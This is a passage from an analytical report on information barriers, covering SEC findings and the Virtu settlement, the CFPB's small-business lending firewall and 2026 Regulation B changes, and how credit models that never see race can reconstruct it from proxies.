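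The examiners also found a great deal of informal, undocumented contact between people who held confidential information and people who sold or traded securities. Firms said there were too many of these conversations to document, and they relied on general prohibitions and on staff to report themselves. In other cases, a firm deliberately gave a trader confidential information for a business reason but did not specifically review the trading that followed.

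Technical and physical controls also had gaps. In its summary of the report, the law firm Proskauer mentions confidential work areas with glass walls, and IT and operations staff who supported those areas but had no physical barrier around them. Some firms did not systematically review employees' moves from the confidential side to the trading side, which are like an analyst's move from a lender's fairness team to its modelling team. Each user had a unique login to the online data rooms where firms share deal documents, but some firms did not keep the access records after the deal closed.

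Monitoring was sometimes superficial. Proskauer notes that some firms checked who had sent and received emails but not their contents, or left out the emails of compliance and IT staff, who had access to a lot of information. Some compliance staff recorded that they had reviewed a suspicious trade but not why they had cleared it. Better-run firms blocked remote logins and copying to removable storage, and tracked which employees had opened sensitive files.

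These findings describe missing controls and don't show how often anyone misused the information. Even perfect records wouldn't capture everything. *Turning a blind eye*, a 2020 ethnography of large New York investment banks, describes people crossing Chinese walls through "non-verbalized and embodied exchanges of information", some of them legal in themselves.

 A recording of calls and emails would miss such exchanges.

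### The Virtu case

The SEC's case against Virtu concerned a much simpler weakness. Virtu Americas, a large broker-dealer, carried out trades for institutional customers such as investment funds and also traded for its own profit. It told customers that information barriers separated the two businesses.

The SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at Virtu and its affiliates could open the database of customers' completed trades, using two widely shared generic usernames and passwords. The database held customers' names, what they had bought or sold, the prices and the amounts. A Virtu trader who saw that a large customer had been buying a share all day could guess that the customer would keep buying the next day, and buy first. The SEC accused Virtu of failing to protect the data and of misleading customers about the protection, but did not allege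 that any trader had used the data this way.

Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, rejected the allegations. It said wider access had been only a "hypothetical possibility", and only temporarily, while the firm moved a newly acquired business onto a common database. Virtu said it had found the problem itself, tightened access and voluntarily told SEC examiners in 2019. It also said other controls had reduced the risk, and none of the more than 30,000 documents it supplied showed improper access or use. It suggested that the SEC was acting partly because Virtu had publicly criticised the agency's proposed trading rules.

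If staff shared logins, as the SEC alleged, a lack of evidence of misuse is hard to interpret. A shared account's log normally shows that someone opened a record, but not who. Personal logins are useful even when they keep nobody out, because they let an investigator check afterwards whether a trader looked at a customer's orders before trading.

In August 2024, the judge refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Virtu Financial Inc. et al* reports that the judge wanted the parties to exchange evidence before deciding whether the safeguards were reasonable. The National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports that both sides had agreed that no earlier court decision settled how Section 15(g) applied.

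The court never answered the question, because the parties settled. Under the final judgment of December 2, 2025, Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). The SEC dropped its other claims, including those about misleading customers.

### Why the two bank studies disagree

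The German and currency studies differ in several ways at once, so neither refutes the other.

| | German banks | Currency dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2017 | 2019–2024 |
| Confidential information | What borrowers tell their lender | What dealers know about large trades |
| Possible recipient | The bank's own trading desk | Funds in the same group |
| Measure | Whether trades were in the right direction before news | Whether volume rose around a large trade |
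| Time span | Positions built over up to four weeks | 11-day window |
| Result | Strong signs of a leak | No sign of a leak |

Imprecision probably doesn't explain the currency result. Traders at German relationship banks would have needed tips before about 8% of events to raise their success rate from 26% to 32%, even if every tip led to a successful round trip. If currency funds had received tips that often and reacted as client funds did, their average volume would have risen by about 0.16 standard deviations, well above the plausible range.

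Lee and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference, because the German data come from years when the United States was still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the 2008 crisis. They also treat the 2018 Mizuho case as a landmark in enforcement. Stricter enforcement may well have made banks more careful, but it did not clearly begin in 2018. Shearman & Sterling had already told clients in 2012 that the SEC had recently brought significant cases and imposed substantial fines. The alleged gap at Virtu lasted into the first months covered by the currency data.

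The fines in these two cases also look small beside the possible gains. Haselmann and colleagues estimated an extra gain of about €4.4 million per quarter for a German relationship bank, which is more than Mizuho and Virtu paid together. If enforcement does explain the currency result, banks must fear larger fines, court orders or the loss of clients. The currency study can't show whether enforcement explains the result, because the SEC had authority over every group in it, so there were no dealers and funds with an unenforced wall for comparison.

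There is also some contrary evidence from the years after the crisis. Lee and colleagues cite Kondor and Pintér (2022), who found that funds were more profitable when their group's dealers did a larger share of their trading with well-connected clients. That could mean dealers leaked information to the funds, though profits are a less direct measure of this than the reaction to a particular trade.

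Whether a wall holds may depend as much on the type of information as on enforcement. A borrower's warning about poor profits can stay valuable for weeks, which leaves time for it to leak through a conversation at a meeting or a change in a credit limit. Lee and colleagues expect an advantage in currency trading to last only a few days, so a dealer would have to pass it on quickly, probably by a phone call or message that the firm records. Their 11-day window suits such short-lived information but could miss a slower leak. Their method also starts from a large trade by the party that holds the information. A loan officer makes no such trade, so it could not have found the German leak.

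The German banks also traded for their own profit, whereas funds manage other people's money, so a banking group may gain less from tipping off its funds. But the strong response among sister funds suggests that groups do share information with their funds when no wall prevents it.

For a lender that holds data on race, the most important difference between these cases could be risk management. German banks need somebody above the wall to act on information from both sides, whereas a dealer and a fund that invests outsiders' money probably have less need of such a link. The lender's fairness team more closely resembles the German case, because its findings are of little use unless somebody changes the scoring model.

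Nobody has yet separated these explanations. One test would be to repeat the German study with trades from after 2017, when new European reporting rules replaced the German ones. The banks and the type of information would be largely the same, but enforcement would be more recent. If the well-timed trades had disappeared, stricter enforcement would be a more convincing explanation. If they had continued, the more likely cause would be the way lending information moves through a bank.

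## The firewall in United States small-business lending law

From 2028, large small-business lenders in the United States will have to collect the race of business owners and, in principle, keep it from the staff who decide on their loans. Both requirements come from Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which in 2010 amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules. The CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking* lists the law's two purposes as helping to enforce fair-lending laws and identifying the needs of women-owned, minority-owned and small businesses.

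A lender covered by the rule must ask each small business that applies for credit whether women or minorities own it. It must also ask for the ethnicity, race and sex of each person who directly owns at least 25% of the business. Applicants may refuse to answer. The lender has to store the answers separately from the rest of the application and report them to the CFPB every year. It also has to keep them from employees who take part in the decision, a duty known as the firewall. Mortgage lenders, who report data under an older law, have no such duty.

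### The rule clause by clause

The firewall is section 1002.108 of Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall* sets out the section's four paragraphs with official commentary.

Paragraph (a) defines a person "involved in making any determination" as anyone who takes part in a decision about a specific application or a specific applicant's creditworthiness. This includes an underwriter who refuses a loan, a colleague who only recommends a higher interest rate, and a committee member who is outvoted. The definition excludes people whose decisions affect applications in general, and one of the commentary's examples of such work is "designing or programming computer or other systems". It also excludes a clerk who collects the answers and passes them on.

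Under the same paragraph, an employee who is involved still "should have access" to the answers if they might need to collect, see or use them in an assigned job. The lender decides whether this applies, and can decide for everyone with the same job description. For example, a bank's loan officers might both help applicants with the form and recommend approval or refusal. If their job description mentions explaining the questions about race, the bank may give all of them access. It does not have to hire staff, upgrade systems or change its procedures to keep more people out.

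Paragraph (b) bars an involved employee or officer of the lender, or of an affiliated company, from having access to the applicant's answers. The ban applies to each applicant separately, so it doesn't stop an underwriter from seeing the answers of businesses whose applications somebody else is handling.

Paragraph (c) lifts the ban where separation is "not feasible", a condition that is met whenever the lender determines that the employee should have access. The lender doesn't have to analyse feasibility separately, so a bank that could easily separate the answers may still use the exception if the employee's duties might require access. But a bank that gives access to its loan officers can give it to its underwriters or chief executive only if it decides that they should have it too.

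Under paragraph (d), a lender that uses the exception must notify each applicant whose answers such an employee will access. The lender must give the notice before or with the questions, and must state in it that people involved in the decision may see the answers. An applicant who objects can then decline to answer.

### What decision-makers may still know

The firewall covers the applicant's answers and any record that identifies those answers, but not the same facts learned from another source. An underwriter who knows an owner's race through a social or business relationship may still decide on the application. An underwriter may also see that a business qualifies for a government programme for women-owned firms.

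The same reasoning leaves names, addresses and appearance outside the ban, even though the commentary to the firewall doesn't specifically discuss them. The owner's name and the firm's address are ordinary parts of a loan file, and a loan officer who meets the owner can form an impression of their race and sex without reading the form. BISG, the method for estimating race described earlier, uses a surname and an address, although a business address is probably a weaker guide than a home address.

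These gaps are understandable, since no rule can make bankers forget the applicants they have met. The firewall restricts access only to the answers to the new questions, so it can at most keep those answers from adding to what decision-makers already know. A lender can comply fully even if its underwriters know the race of most applicants.

### An automated underwriting pipeline

The ban covers an "employee or officer", which makes it hard to apply to software. Suppose a lender takes applications online, a scoring model approves or refuses most of them without human review, and an underwriter handles the borderline cases. The table shows who or what may have the owners' answers under the firewall alone.

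| Part of the pipeline | Access to the answers |
|---|---|
| Fairness analyst who compares approval rates | Allowed, because the analyst decides no specific application |
| Data scientist who trains the model | Allowed, because designing systems doesn't count as involvement |
| Manager who sets the cut-off score for everyone | Allowed, because the decision affects applications generally |
| Staff of an unaffiliated vendor | Allowed, even if they assess specific applications |
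| Scoring model that decides alone | No clear answer, because a model is not an employee or officer |
| Underwriter who reviews borderline cases | Forbidden, unless the lender uses the exception and gives notice |
| Underwriter who sees a score computed partly from the answers | No clear answer, because the score may not identify them |

The firewall doesn't mention models, but another part of Regulation B closes the most obvious gap. Under its commentary on statistically sound credit scoring systems, age is the only characteristic protected by ECOA that a lender may use as a variable, so the lender can't feed the owners' race into such a model.

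That restriction doesn't prevent less direct influence. Like bank staff above the wall, the manager in the table may study every applicant's race and then move the cut-off. The firewall doesn't apply because the manager isn't discussing a particular application. A data scientist may likewise study the answers before choosing which permitted inputs the model will use. Doing either to favour one group could break the general ban on discrimination, but somebody would have to prove the motive.

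The data scientist's role can also shift from general to specific decisions during a project. Suppose they later check why the model rejected a particular business and recommend approving it. They have now taken part in a specific decision, so the ban covers that applicant's answers, which they may already have seen in the data used to test the model. The commentary makes an exception for knowledge from unrelated activities, but this knowledge came from the lender's own questions. The commentary doesn't explain whether the data scientist must withdraw.

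Features derived from applicants' answers about race raise a similar problem. If the fairness team sent the underwriter an adjustment with one value for each racial group, the underwriter could read an applicant's answer from it, so it would probably count as a record that identifies the answer. An adjustment that blended race with 20 other inputs would carry some of the same information without identifying anyone's answer. The firewall doesn't limit how much a feature may reveal or require the lender to measure it. Using either adjustment to decide on a loan could still break the separate ban on discrimination.

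### Objections and the May 2026 rule

The CFPB issued its first final rule in 2023. After lawsuits and postponements, it revised the rule on May 1, 2026, before any compliance date had arrived. The revised rule, *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), kept the firewall and changed it only by no longer protecting answers to a question about LGBTQI+ ownership.

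Several banks had asked the CFPB to abolish the firewall. They argued that it would slow decisions and raise costs, and that small banks could not separate the answers without hiring staff and redesigning their systems. At a community bank, the same person may take the application, assess it and sit on the credit committee, and often knows the owner. Banks also objected to the notice because they feared that applicants would doubt their impartiality and turn to larger competitors that didn't have to give one. A trade association complained that the notice served only to "paper the file".

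The CFPB replied that it could not drop the firewall because the statute explicitly requires one. Congress knew that mortgage lenders had no firewall when it imposed this one. On cost, the CFPB pointed to the exception, which lets a bank whose staff have several roles decide that they should have access, without having to reorganise. It defended the notice as useful to applicants who are deciding whether to answer, and added that banks may choose their own wording.

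This answers the complaint about cost well, but it also shows how little separation the law requires. A bank can comply with a suitable job description and a sentence on a form. Applicants are then protected only if they notice that sentence and refuse to answer, which would also leave the fairness team with less data.

The revised rule removes most small banks from coverage. It applies to lenders that made at least 1,000 covered small-business loans in each of the two preceding calendar years, up from 100 in the 2023 version. It now defines a small business as one with annual revenue of $1 million or less, down from $5 million. The rule also excludes farm loans, loans of $1,000 or less, and merchant cash advances, in which a business sells a share of its future revenue for a lump sum.

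The CFPB estimates that the rule still covers about 170 banks and credit unions, down from about 1,700 under the earlier rule, and that only about five of the 170 are small. Around 30 online lenders also remain covered. The CFPB still expects the rule to cover 92% to 93% of small-business loans by banks and credit unions. The remaining lenders are therefore mostly those best able to keep a firewall, as one trade association acknowledged when it contrasted large, automated institutions with community banks. They are probably also the most likely to use scoring models, and the firewall's wording is least clear about how it applies to those models.

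Compliance starts on January 1, 2028, so no outcome data exist yet. Lenders will submit the first full year of data by June 1, 2029, and the CFPB does not intend to penalise good-faith errors in that year's data. The revised rule dropped loan prices and reasons for refusal from the data lenders must report. Researchers may eventually be able to use these data to compare approval rates by race, but not interest rates. An approval gap would not by itself show that a firewall had leaked, since proxies can also produce one.

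### The April 2026 change to Regulation B

United States law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently based on a protected attribute or an intentional stand-in for it, such as when a lender refuses women because they are women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that has an unjustified unequal effect, whatever the motive. For example, a minimum loan size could have a disparate impact if it excludes far more women than men and serves no sufficient business need.

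Regulation B had recognised disparate impact in credit since 1977, under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a separate rule published on April 22 and effective July 21, removed the test, and the regulation now provides that ECOA doesn't include it. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

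The dispute is mainly about how to read the statute. ECOA forbids creditors to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this wording concerns motives, whereas the Fair Housing Act also forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which concerns results. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report on ECOA that expressly allowed courts to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. They also note that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA are to consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that this provision could refer to different degrees of intent.

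The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though with little analysis, and two have assumed it without deciding. One of the two rulings that found the claims allowed was later vacated on other grounds. The CFPB accepts that courts have the final word on what a statute means. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's new reading. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that the change goes against 50 years of consistent authority.

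### Why withholding the field is no longer close to enough

The change matters most for lenders whose barriers work as designed. The lender in the earlier example is one of these. Its postcode feature leads it to approve 70% of one group but 30% of another, although nobody on the decision side can see applicants' race.

Under the old effects test, the lender would have had to show that the feature served a legitimate business need. The feature could still have been unlawful if another method would have served that need reasonably well with a smaller gap. Under the new rule, an applicant has to show that someone chose or used the feature to favour or harm a group. The firewall leaves the gap unchanged but can make it harder to challenge legally, because the firewall's access records are evidence that the decision-makers never saw the answers.

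Consumer groups, state attorneys general and others warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that the ban on intentional proxies still applies, and that liability for unequal effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. But a model can assemble a proxy from many inputs during training without anyone intending it. Experiments on credit models that never receive data on race illustrate this.

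The rule also leaves unclear how a lender can safely act on its fairness team's findings. If the team reports that the postcode feature works as a proxy and the lender keeps it because it predicts defaults, the lender knows about the unequal effect but may not intend it. The new commentary doesn't specify what knowledge alone would prove. Replacing the feature specifically to raise one group's approval rate might also carry a risk, since the commentary covers intentional advantages as well as disadvantages. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined to add such guidance and left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone could support a claim of disparate treatment.

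Other laws may still forbid an unequal effect. The Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, but it would not normally cover a loan to buy a delivery van. Some state laws also recognise disparate impact, so a model could be lawful under the CFPB's reading of federal law but still open to challenge under state law.

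## Credit models that never see race

A scoring model can reconstruct applicants' race through the weights it gives its inputs, even when race is not one of them. This is easiest to see in a model with only one input.

### How a withheld attribute changes the weights

Suppose a repayment score y depends on an applicant's years in their current job, x, and on their group, a, which is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else:

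y = k + b·x + c·a + e.

Here k is a constant and e is chance variation unrelated to x or a. The weight c reflects differences in repayment between the groups among people with equal job tenure, due to factors such as family wealth that the lender doesn't record.

The information barrier withholds a, so the lender fits a regression on x alone. Least squares, the standard method, sets the weight on x to Cov(x,y)/Var(x), which is how much x and y vary together divided by how much x varies. Substituting the equation for y gives

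Cov(x,y)/Var(x) = b + c·Cov(x,a)/Var(x).

If b = 2, c = −1 and Cov(x,a)/Var(x) = 0.5, the weight is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The positive ratio means that members of the group tend to have longer tenure. A year in the job is really worth 2 points, but the model adds only 1.5, because long tenure is also a sign of belonging to the group with lower scores. This penalty applies to everyone with long tenure, including people outside the group.

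The extra term disappears if x is unrelated to the group, or if the group makes no difference to the outcome once x is known (c = 0). A proxy's correlation with race therefore distorts the weights only if race also helps to predict the outcome once x is known.

With many inputs, the same algebra gives

score without a = k + b·x + c·â(x),

where b·x now stands for all the inputs multiplied by their true weights, and â(x) is the best linear guess of the applicant's group from those inputs. The regression produces exactly the scores it would have produced if somebody had built a race predictor and fed its output into the model, with the weight that race itself would have had. This is proxy reconstruction without any separate step in which it happens.

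Under the formula, using the attribute directly would add c to the gap between the groups' average scores, while using it through proxies adds c times R², where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. The table shows this for the simple features from the start of the report, each present in 70% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size.

| Independent features | AUC for guessing the group | Share of the direct effect that remains |
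|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 49% |
| 11 | 0.97 | 68% |

Withholding the attribute removes almost two-thirds of its direct effect, even when three other features predict it with an AUC of 0.84. The features reproduce less of the effect for small groups. If the group makes up a tenth of applicants, they reproduce 17% of the direct effect rather than 36%, although the AUC is the same. These figures are rough guides for real data, where features overlap and a flexible model can extract more than a linear one.

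### Guessing race from a surname and an address

BISG makes the same kind of guess openly, from two fields that almost every loan file contains. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

P(group | surname, neighbourhood) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(neighbourhood | group).

In a hypothetical example, an applicant's surname is Jackson, and 50% of people with that surname are Black, 40% are white and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood has 3,600 white residents, 200 Black residents and 160 others. The whole country has 200 million white people, 40 million Black people and 80 million others.

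1. Divide each group's local residents by its national population. The neighbourhood is home to 18 of every million white people, 5 of every million Black people and 2 of every million others.
2. Multiply these rates by the surname percentages.
3. Divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

| Group | From the surname | Local residents per million of the group | Product | Estimate |
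|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 18 | 7.2 | 73% |
| Black | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Other | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 2% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant had an even chance of being Black, and adding the address halved that chance. Multiplying the surname percentages by the neighbourhood's racial make-up, which is about 5% Black, would have given an estimate of only 6%. That is too low because it counts the national proportions twice, as the surname percentages already reflect them.

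BISG assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, so that Black people called Jackson are as likely to live in a given neighbourhood as other Black people. The probabilities it produces can be useful to a lender auditing decisions on thousands of applicants, but they can still be wrong about a particular person.

Even so, anyone on the decision side who has names, addresses and public census tables can use the method to rebuild a rough copy of the race table.

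### Averaging the attribute out

If proxy effects arise because race is left out when the model learns its weights, one solution is to include it at that stage only. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method of this kind in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*.

The lender first fits the model with the attribute included, which in the example gives the true weights of 2 for tenure and −1 for group membership. When it scores applicants, it replaces each person's value of a with the population average, so two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. With two groups of equal size, the average is 0.5, so every applicant loses half a point, and a year of tenure still counts for the full 2 points.

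The next table compares this with the alternatives, both when the disadvantaged group has a year more tenure on average and when it has a year less. The gap is the group's average score minus everyone else's.

| | Group has longer tenure | Group has shorter tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on tenure if race is withheld | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight on tenure if race is averaged out | 2 | 2 |
| Gap if the model uses race directly | +1 | −3 |
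| Gap if race is withheld | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Gap if race is averaged out | +2 | −2 |

The right-hand column is probably closer to most lending, because disadvantaged groups tend to have less of what lenders reward, such as income and savings. A model without race then gives those inputs too much weight. Averaging race out removes this proxy effect but leaves a gap of 2 points, because the groups differ in tenure.

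According to Pope and Sydnor's abstract, the method preserves accuracy better than banning contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores. The same is true in the example. Compared with a model that simply withholds race, averaging race out adds 0.125 to the mean squared error. Dropping tenure adds 1.125 in the left-hand case (9 times as much) and 3.125 in the right-hand case (25 times as much).

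The drawback is that the lender has to train the model on data that includes race. The race data stays on the analytics side, where the lender fits the model, and only the finished weights pass to the decision side. Changing an applicant's recorded race when the model scores them has no effect. But a full noninterference test starts from the stored race records, and changing those used in training would alter the weights and therefore everyone's score.

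Such a lender still faces legal risk. Regulation B bans race as a variable in credit scoring systems, but it isn't clear whether the ban covers a variable that appears only in training. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, writes that the Supreme Court has "emphatically and repeatedly rejected" statistical generalisations about groups as an excuse for discriminating against individuals. A model with race averaged out arguably generalises less about race than one that reconstructs it from proxies. But a lender that adopts the method to raise one group's scores has acted with race in mind, and the 2026 changes to Regulation B also cover intentional advantages. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, also questions whether a lender may include a protected characteristic to reduce disparities, though she notes that several scholars read the law as more nuanced.

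### When a better model widens the gap without guessing race

A credit model that never sees race can still produce racial gaps by reconstructing race from proxies. A more flexible model can also widen those gaps just by measuring ordinary risks more accurately.

Suppose borrowers with low, medium and high debts default at rates of 2%, 3% and 10%, whatever their race. In one group, 40% have low debts, 50% medium and 10% high. In another group of equal size, the figures are 40%, 20% and 40%. A model that fits a straight line through the three debt levels predicts average default rates of 3.8% and 4.9% for the two groups. A flexible model that learns the true rates predicts 3.3% and 5.4%, so the gap nearly doubles. Guessing an applicant's race would not improve this model's predictions, because race adds no information once debt is known.

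Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied which of these mechanisms matters more in United States mortgages. They call the recovery of excluded characteristics "triangulation" and contrast it with a model's flexibility to find real relationships in the data. Using data on actual loans, they predicted default with both traditional statistical models and machine learning, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. They then used a simple model of the credit market to work out who would get a loan and at what interest rate.

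The results were mixed for minority borrowers. In Gillis's summary, machine learning would let more people borrow and slightly narrow the gaps in acceptance between racial and ethnic groups, but it would widen the gaps in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. Fuster and colleagues attributed the changes mainly to flexibility rather than triangulation.

One way to separate the two explanations is to give race to the simple model. If the complex model's advantage came only from reconstructing race, the simple model should now match it. If most of the advantage remains, the complex model must be making better use of the ordinary variables.

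This finding implies that even a perfect information barrier, which removed every trace of race that isn't also information about repayment, would have left most of the wider gap in interest rates in place. The finding comes from mortgage data, however, and Gillis points out that real lenders don't use exactly the same variables and methods. A lender with shopping records or phone data would have much more data from which to infer race.

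### Removing the proxies too

In "The Input Fallacy," Gillis argues that lending law is wrong to try to control what a model does by controlling what goes into it. She objects to removing race, removing its proxies, and limiting models to a list of approved inputs.

She tested these policies by simulating a lender, using mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The data didn't include defaults, so she fitted a model of which applications lenders had refused and scaled the results to published default rates. Her simulated defaults may therefore reproduce any discrimination in the original refusals, and the sizes of the racial gaps she found are not estimates for real borrowers. Her tests of whether the inputs reveal protected characteristics are more reliable because they don't depend on the simulated defaults.

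In those tests, the other variables predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.90 and whether an applicant was older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84. Age and marital status are both protected characteristics in lending. She treats these figures as a lower bound because the data set holds mostly traditional lending variables.

Gillis found that mortgage variables identified Black borrowers better than postcode areas, the more obvious proxy, at nearly every cut-off. The AUCs were 0.86 for the mortgage variables and 0.79 for the postcode areas. (Her text gives the higher figure for postcode areas, but this looks like a slip, since it contradicts her description of the curves.) A lender that deleted only the postcode would have kept the stronger proxy.

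Gillis then removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not disappear. Some of the reduction had little to do with race, because a model with fewer inputs makes more similar predictions for all borrowers. A lender with no inputs would give everyone the same score, so there would be no gap.

In their tests with flipped training labels, Ceccon and colleagues removed inputs until the remaining ones predicted the protected attribute no better than chance. Their results are good evidence that removing proxies can reduce the harm from biased records, particularly where the proxies are very strong. In Adult, the income data set, the other columns predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.99, probably because one of them, an easy choice for deletion, records whether a person is a husband or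 a wife.

The German credit data contain no such near-perfect copy of age, but the weaker proxies could still pass on a severe bias. Ceccon and colleagues ran the same label test on these data, flipping good labels to bad for applicants aged 25 or under. They compared how often the model recognised creditworthy applicants in the older and younger groups. The gap was 7 percentage points with the original labels and 25 with all the young applicants' good labels flipped. With a fifth of them flipped, it was 10 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a data set of this size.

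Many inputs that reveal race or age also help predict repayment, so removing them can make predictions less accurate. Gillis found that a model restricted to a few traditional variables, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, predicted her simulated defaults less accurately than one with every input except race. She also cites a 2019 CFPB report on an algorithmic lender whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average annual borrowing costs 16% lower on approved loans. The two models differed in both data and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any particular proxy. But it suggests that a short list of approved inputs could exclude people whom a model with more inputs would accept, especially those with little credit history.

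More data can narrow racial gaps in credit scores. Traditional scores may count mortgage payments but not rent, and minority borrowers are more likely to rent. A reliable tenant then looks riskier than an equally reliable homeowner. Adding rent payments would help correct this, but a strict ban on proxies might exclude that data because renting is correlated with race.

Such a ban is also hard to define. Banning every input highly correlated with race would exclude much of what lenders traditionally use to price credit, while banning only inputs that have no value except as a stand-in for race would exclude almost nothing, because even a postcode carries information about local house prices. Gillis discusses a test by Bartlett and colleagues that splits each input into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a remainder, and excludes the input if the remainder is correlated with a protected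 characteristic. She doubts that even the traditional inputs would pass.

### When withholding race creates a gap

Gillis also describes a hypothetical case in which leaving race out causes the disparity. Ability is equally common in two groups, but colleges discriminate against one. A lender can't observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead.

Suppose half of each group has high ability and only high-ability people attend college. In the favoured group, 80% of high-ability people attend, compared with 40% in the other group. Someone who didn't attend has a 17% chance of having high ability if they're from the favoured group and a 38% chance if they're from the other, because colleges rejected more of that group's high-ability people. A model without race has to give everyone who didn't attend the same 29% chance. Its average estimate of high ability is then 57% for the favoured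 group and 43% for the other, although the true figure is 50% for both. A model with race would get both averages right.

Removing proxies cannot fix this, because the model's only input is college attendance, and dropping it would leave the lender with no information about ability. The model needs to treat college attendance differently for different groups, and a barrier around race prevents that. Averaging race out afterwards would also discard most of what the model had learned about how the two groups differ.

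How often real credit data look like this is an empirical question. Gillis argues that nobody can tell in advance whether including race will narrow or widen disparities, though she thinks it is unlikely to narrow them when race is directly related to the outcome.

### What exclusion still achieves

The best reply to Gillis is that excluding race has purposes other than controlling outcomes. It prevents a lender from setting a higher cut-off score for Black applicants, and it is easy to check. An examiner can read a model's list of inputs, whereas nobody can show that race played no part in the decision of a human underwriter who has met the applicant. Gillis accepts this advantage, provided that the lender documents the inputs, and it is considerable because motive is so hard to prove in this area of law.

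An input list doesn't show why someone chose the inputs, and a lender that wanted to discriminate could pick variables for their correlation with race. But that takes more effort, leaves more traces and usually works less well than using race itself. By the rough arithmetic above, proxies with an AUC of 0.70 would pass on about a sixth of the direct effect in groups of equal size.

A correlated input may also be in the model for good reasons. In the formula for a score without a, the term b·x reflects the inputs' own relationship with repayment, and only c·â(x) comes from their use as a proxy for the withheld attribute. An applicant with a low income may score badly mainly because of b·x. Banning income would remove its contribution to both terms, and the lender would have to treat alike applicants who have very different chances of repaying.

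Gillis answers that a lender usually can't separate the two terms for a real input, and certainly can't do so by Pope and Sydnor's method without race in the training data. She also draws a distinction that helps predict where exclusion will fail. Sometimes a protected characteristic predicts default only because it stands in for something the lender hasn't recorded, as race might for wealth. Better data on wealth then reduce c towards zero, and a guess about race improves the model's predictions less. Other characteristics may matter in their own right, such as age, which affects future income. In that case, better data don't shrink c and only make the guess about age more accurate, until a model without age behaves almost like one with it.

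Gillis notes that discrimination in the labour market might make race directly relevant to future income, so a lender can't assume that more data will solve the problem.

### What happens when a model has to equalise outcomes

Gillis proposes that regulators run a lender's pricing rule on a data set of hypothetical borrowers and judge the resulting prices. A lender that expected such a test might train its model to produce similar scores for each group. Recent mathematical work shows that this training would make the model depend more on group membership, even if the barrier still withheld that attribute.

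Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study models that aim for demographic parity, which for scores means the same distribution in both groups. They build on a result by Divol and Gaucher about models that can't use the attribute when making predictions. The most accurate such model that achieves parity relies on two quantities. One is the ordinary prediction, and the other is a measure of how strongly the applicant's inputs point to one group:

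Δ(x) = P(first group | x)/p₁ − P(second group | x)/p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. With two groups of equal size, an applicant who has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group gets 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2. One with a 20% chance gets −1.2. If the inputs give no hint either way, Δ is zero and the model leaves the ordinary prediction alone.

Two applicants with the same expected repayment can therefore receive different scores because one looks more like a member of the first group, regardless of which group each actually belongs to. Generali Lince and colleagues find that a simpler approach, estimating each applicant's group and then applying a separate correction for each group, generally fails to achieve parity.

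Full parity can reduce accuracy severely, so they also derive two ways to achieve partial parity. One makes moderate adjustments across the whole population. The other fully adjusts some people's scores and leaves the rest unchanged. They tested their methods on data about law students and community crime rather than loans, so the loss of accuracy for a lender is unknown. The dependence on Δ, however, doesn't come from the data sets. When a lender withholds race but also requires equal scores, training favors a model that infers who belongs to which group.

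## Facebook advertising: audiences built without protected attributes

A lookalike audience is a group of people an advertising platform selects because they resemble the people on an advertiser's list. On Facebook, the advertiser uploads names, email addresses or phone numbers, perhaps those of its current customers, and Facebook matches them to user accounts. Facebook then looks for other users who share "common qualities" with these matched users, who are called the source audience. The advertiser chooses the lookalike audience's country and its size, from 1% to 10% of that country's population.

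That audience is a downstream feature. An employer that advertises a job to it never handles data on the age or sex of the people in it.

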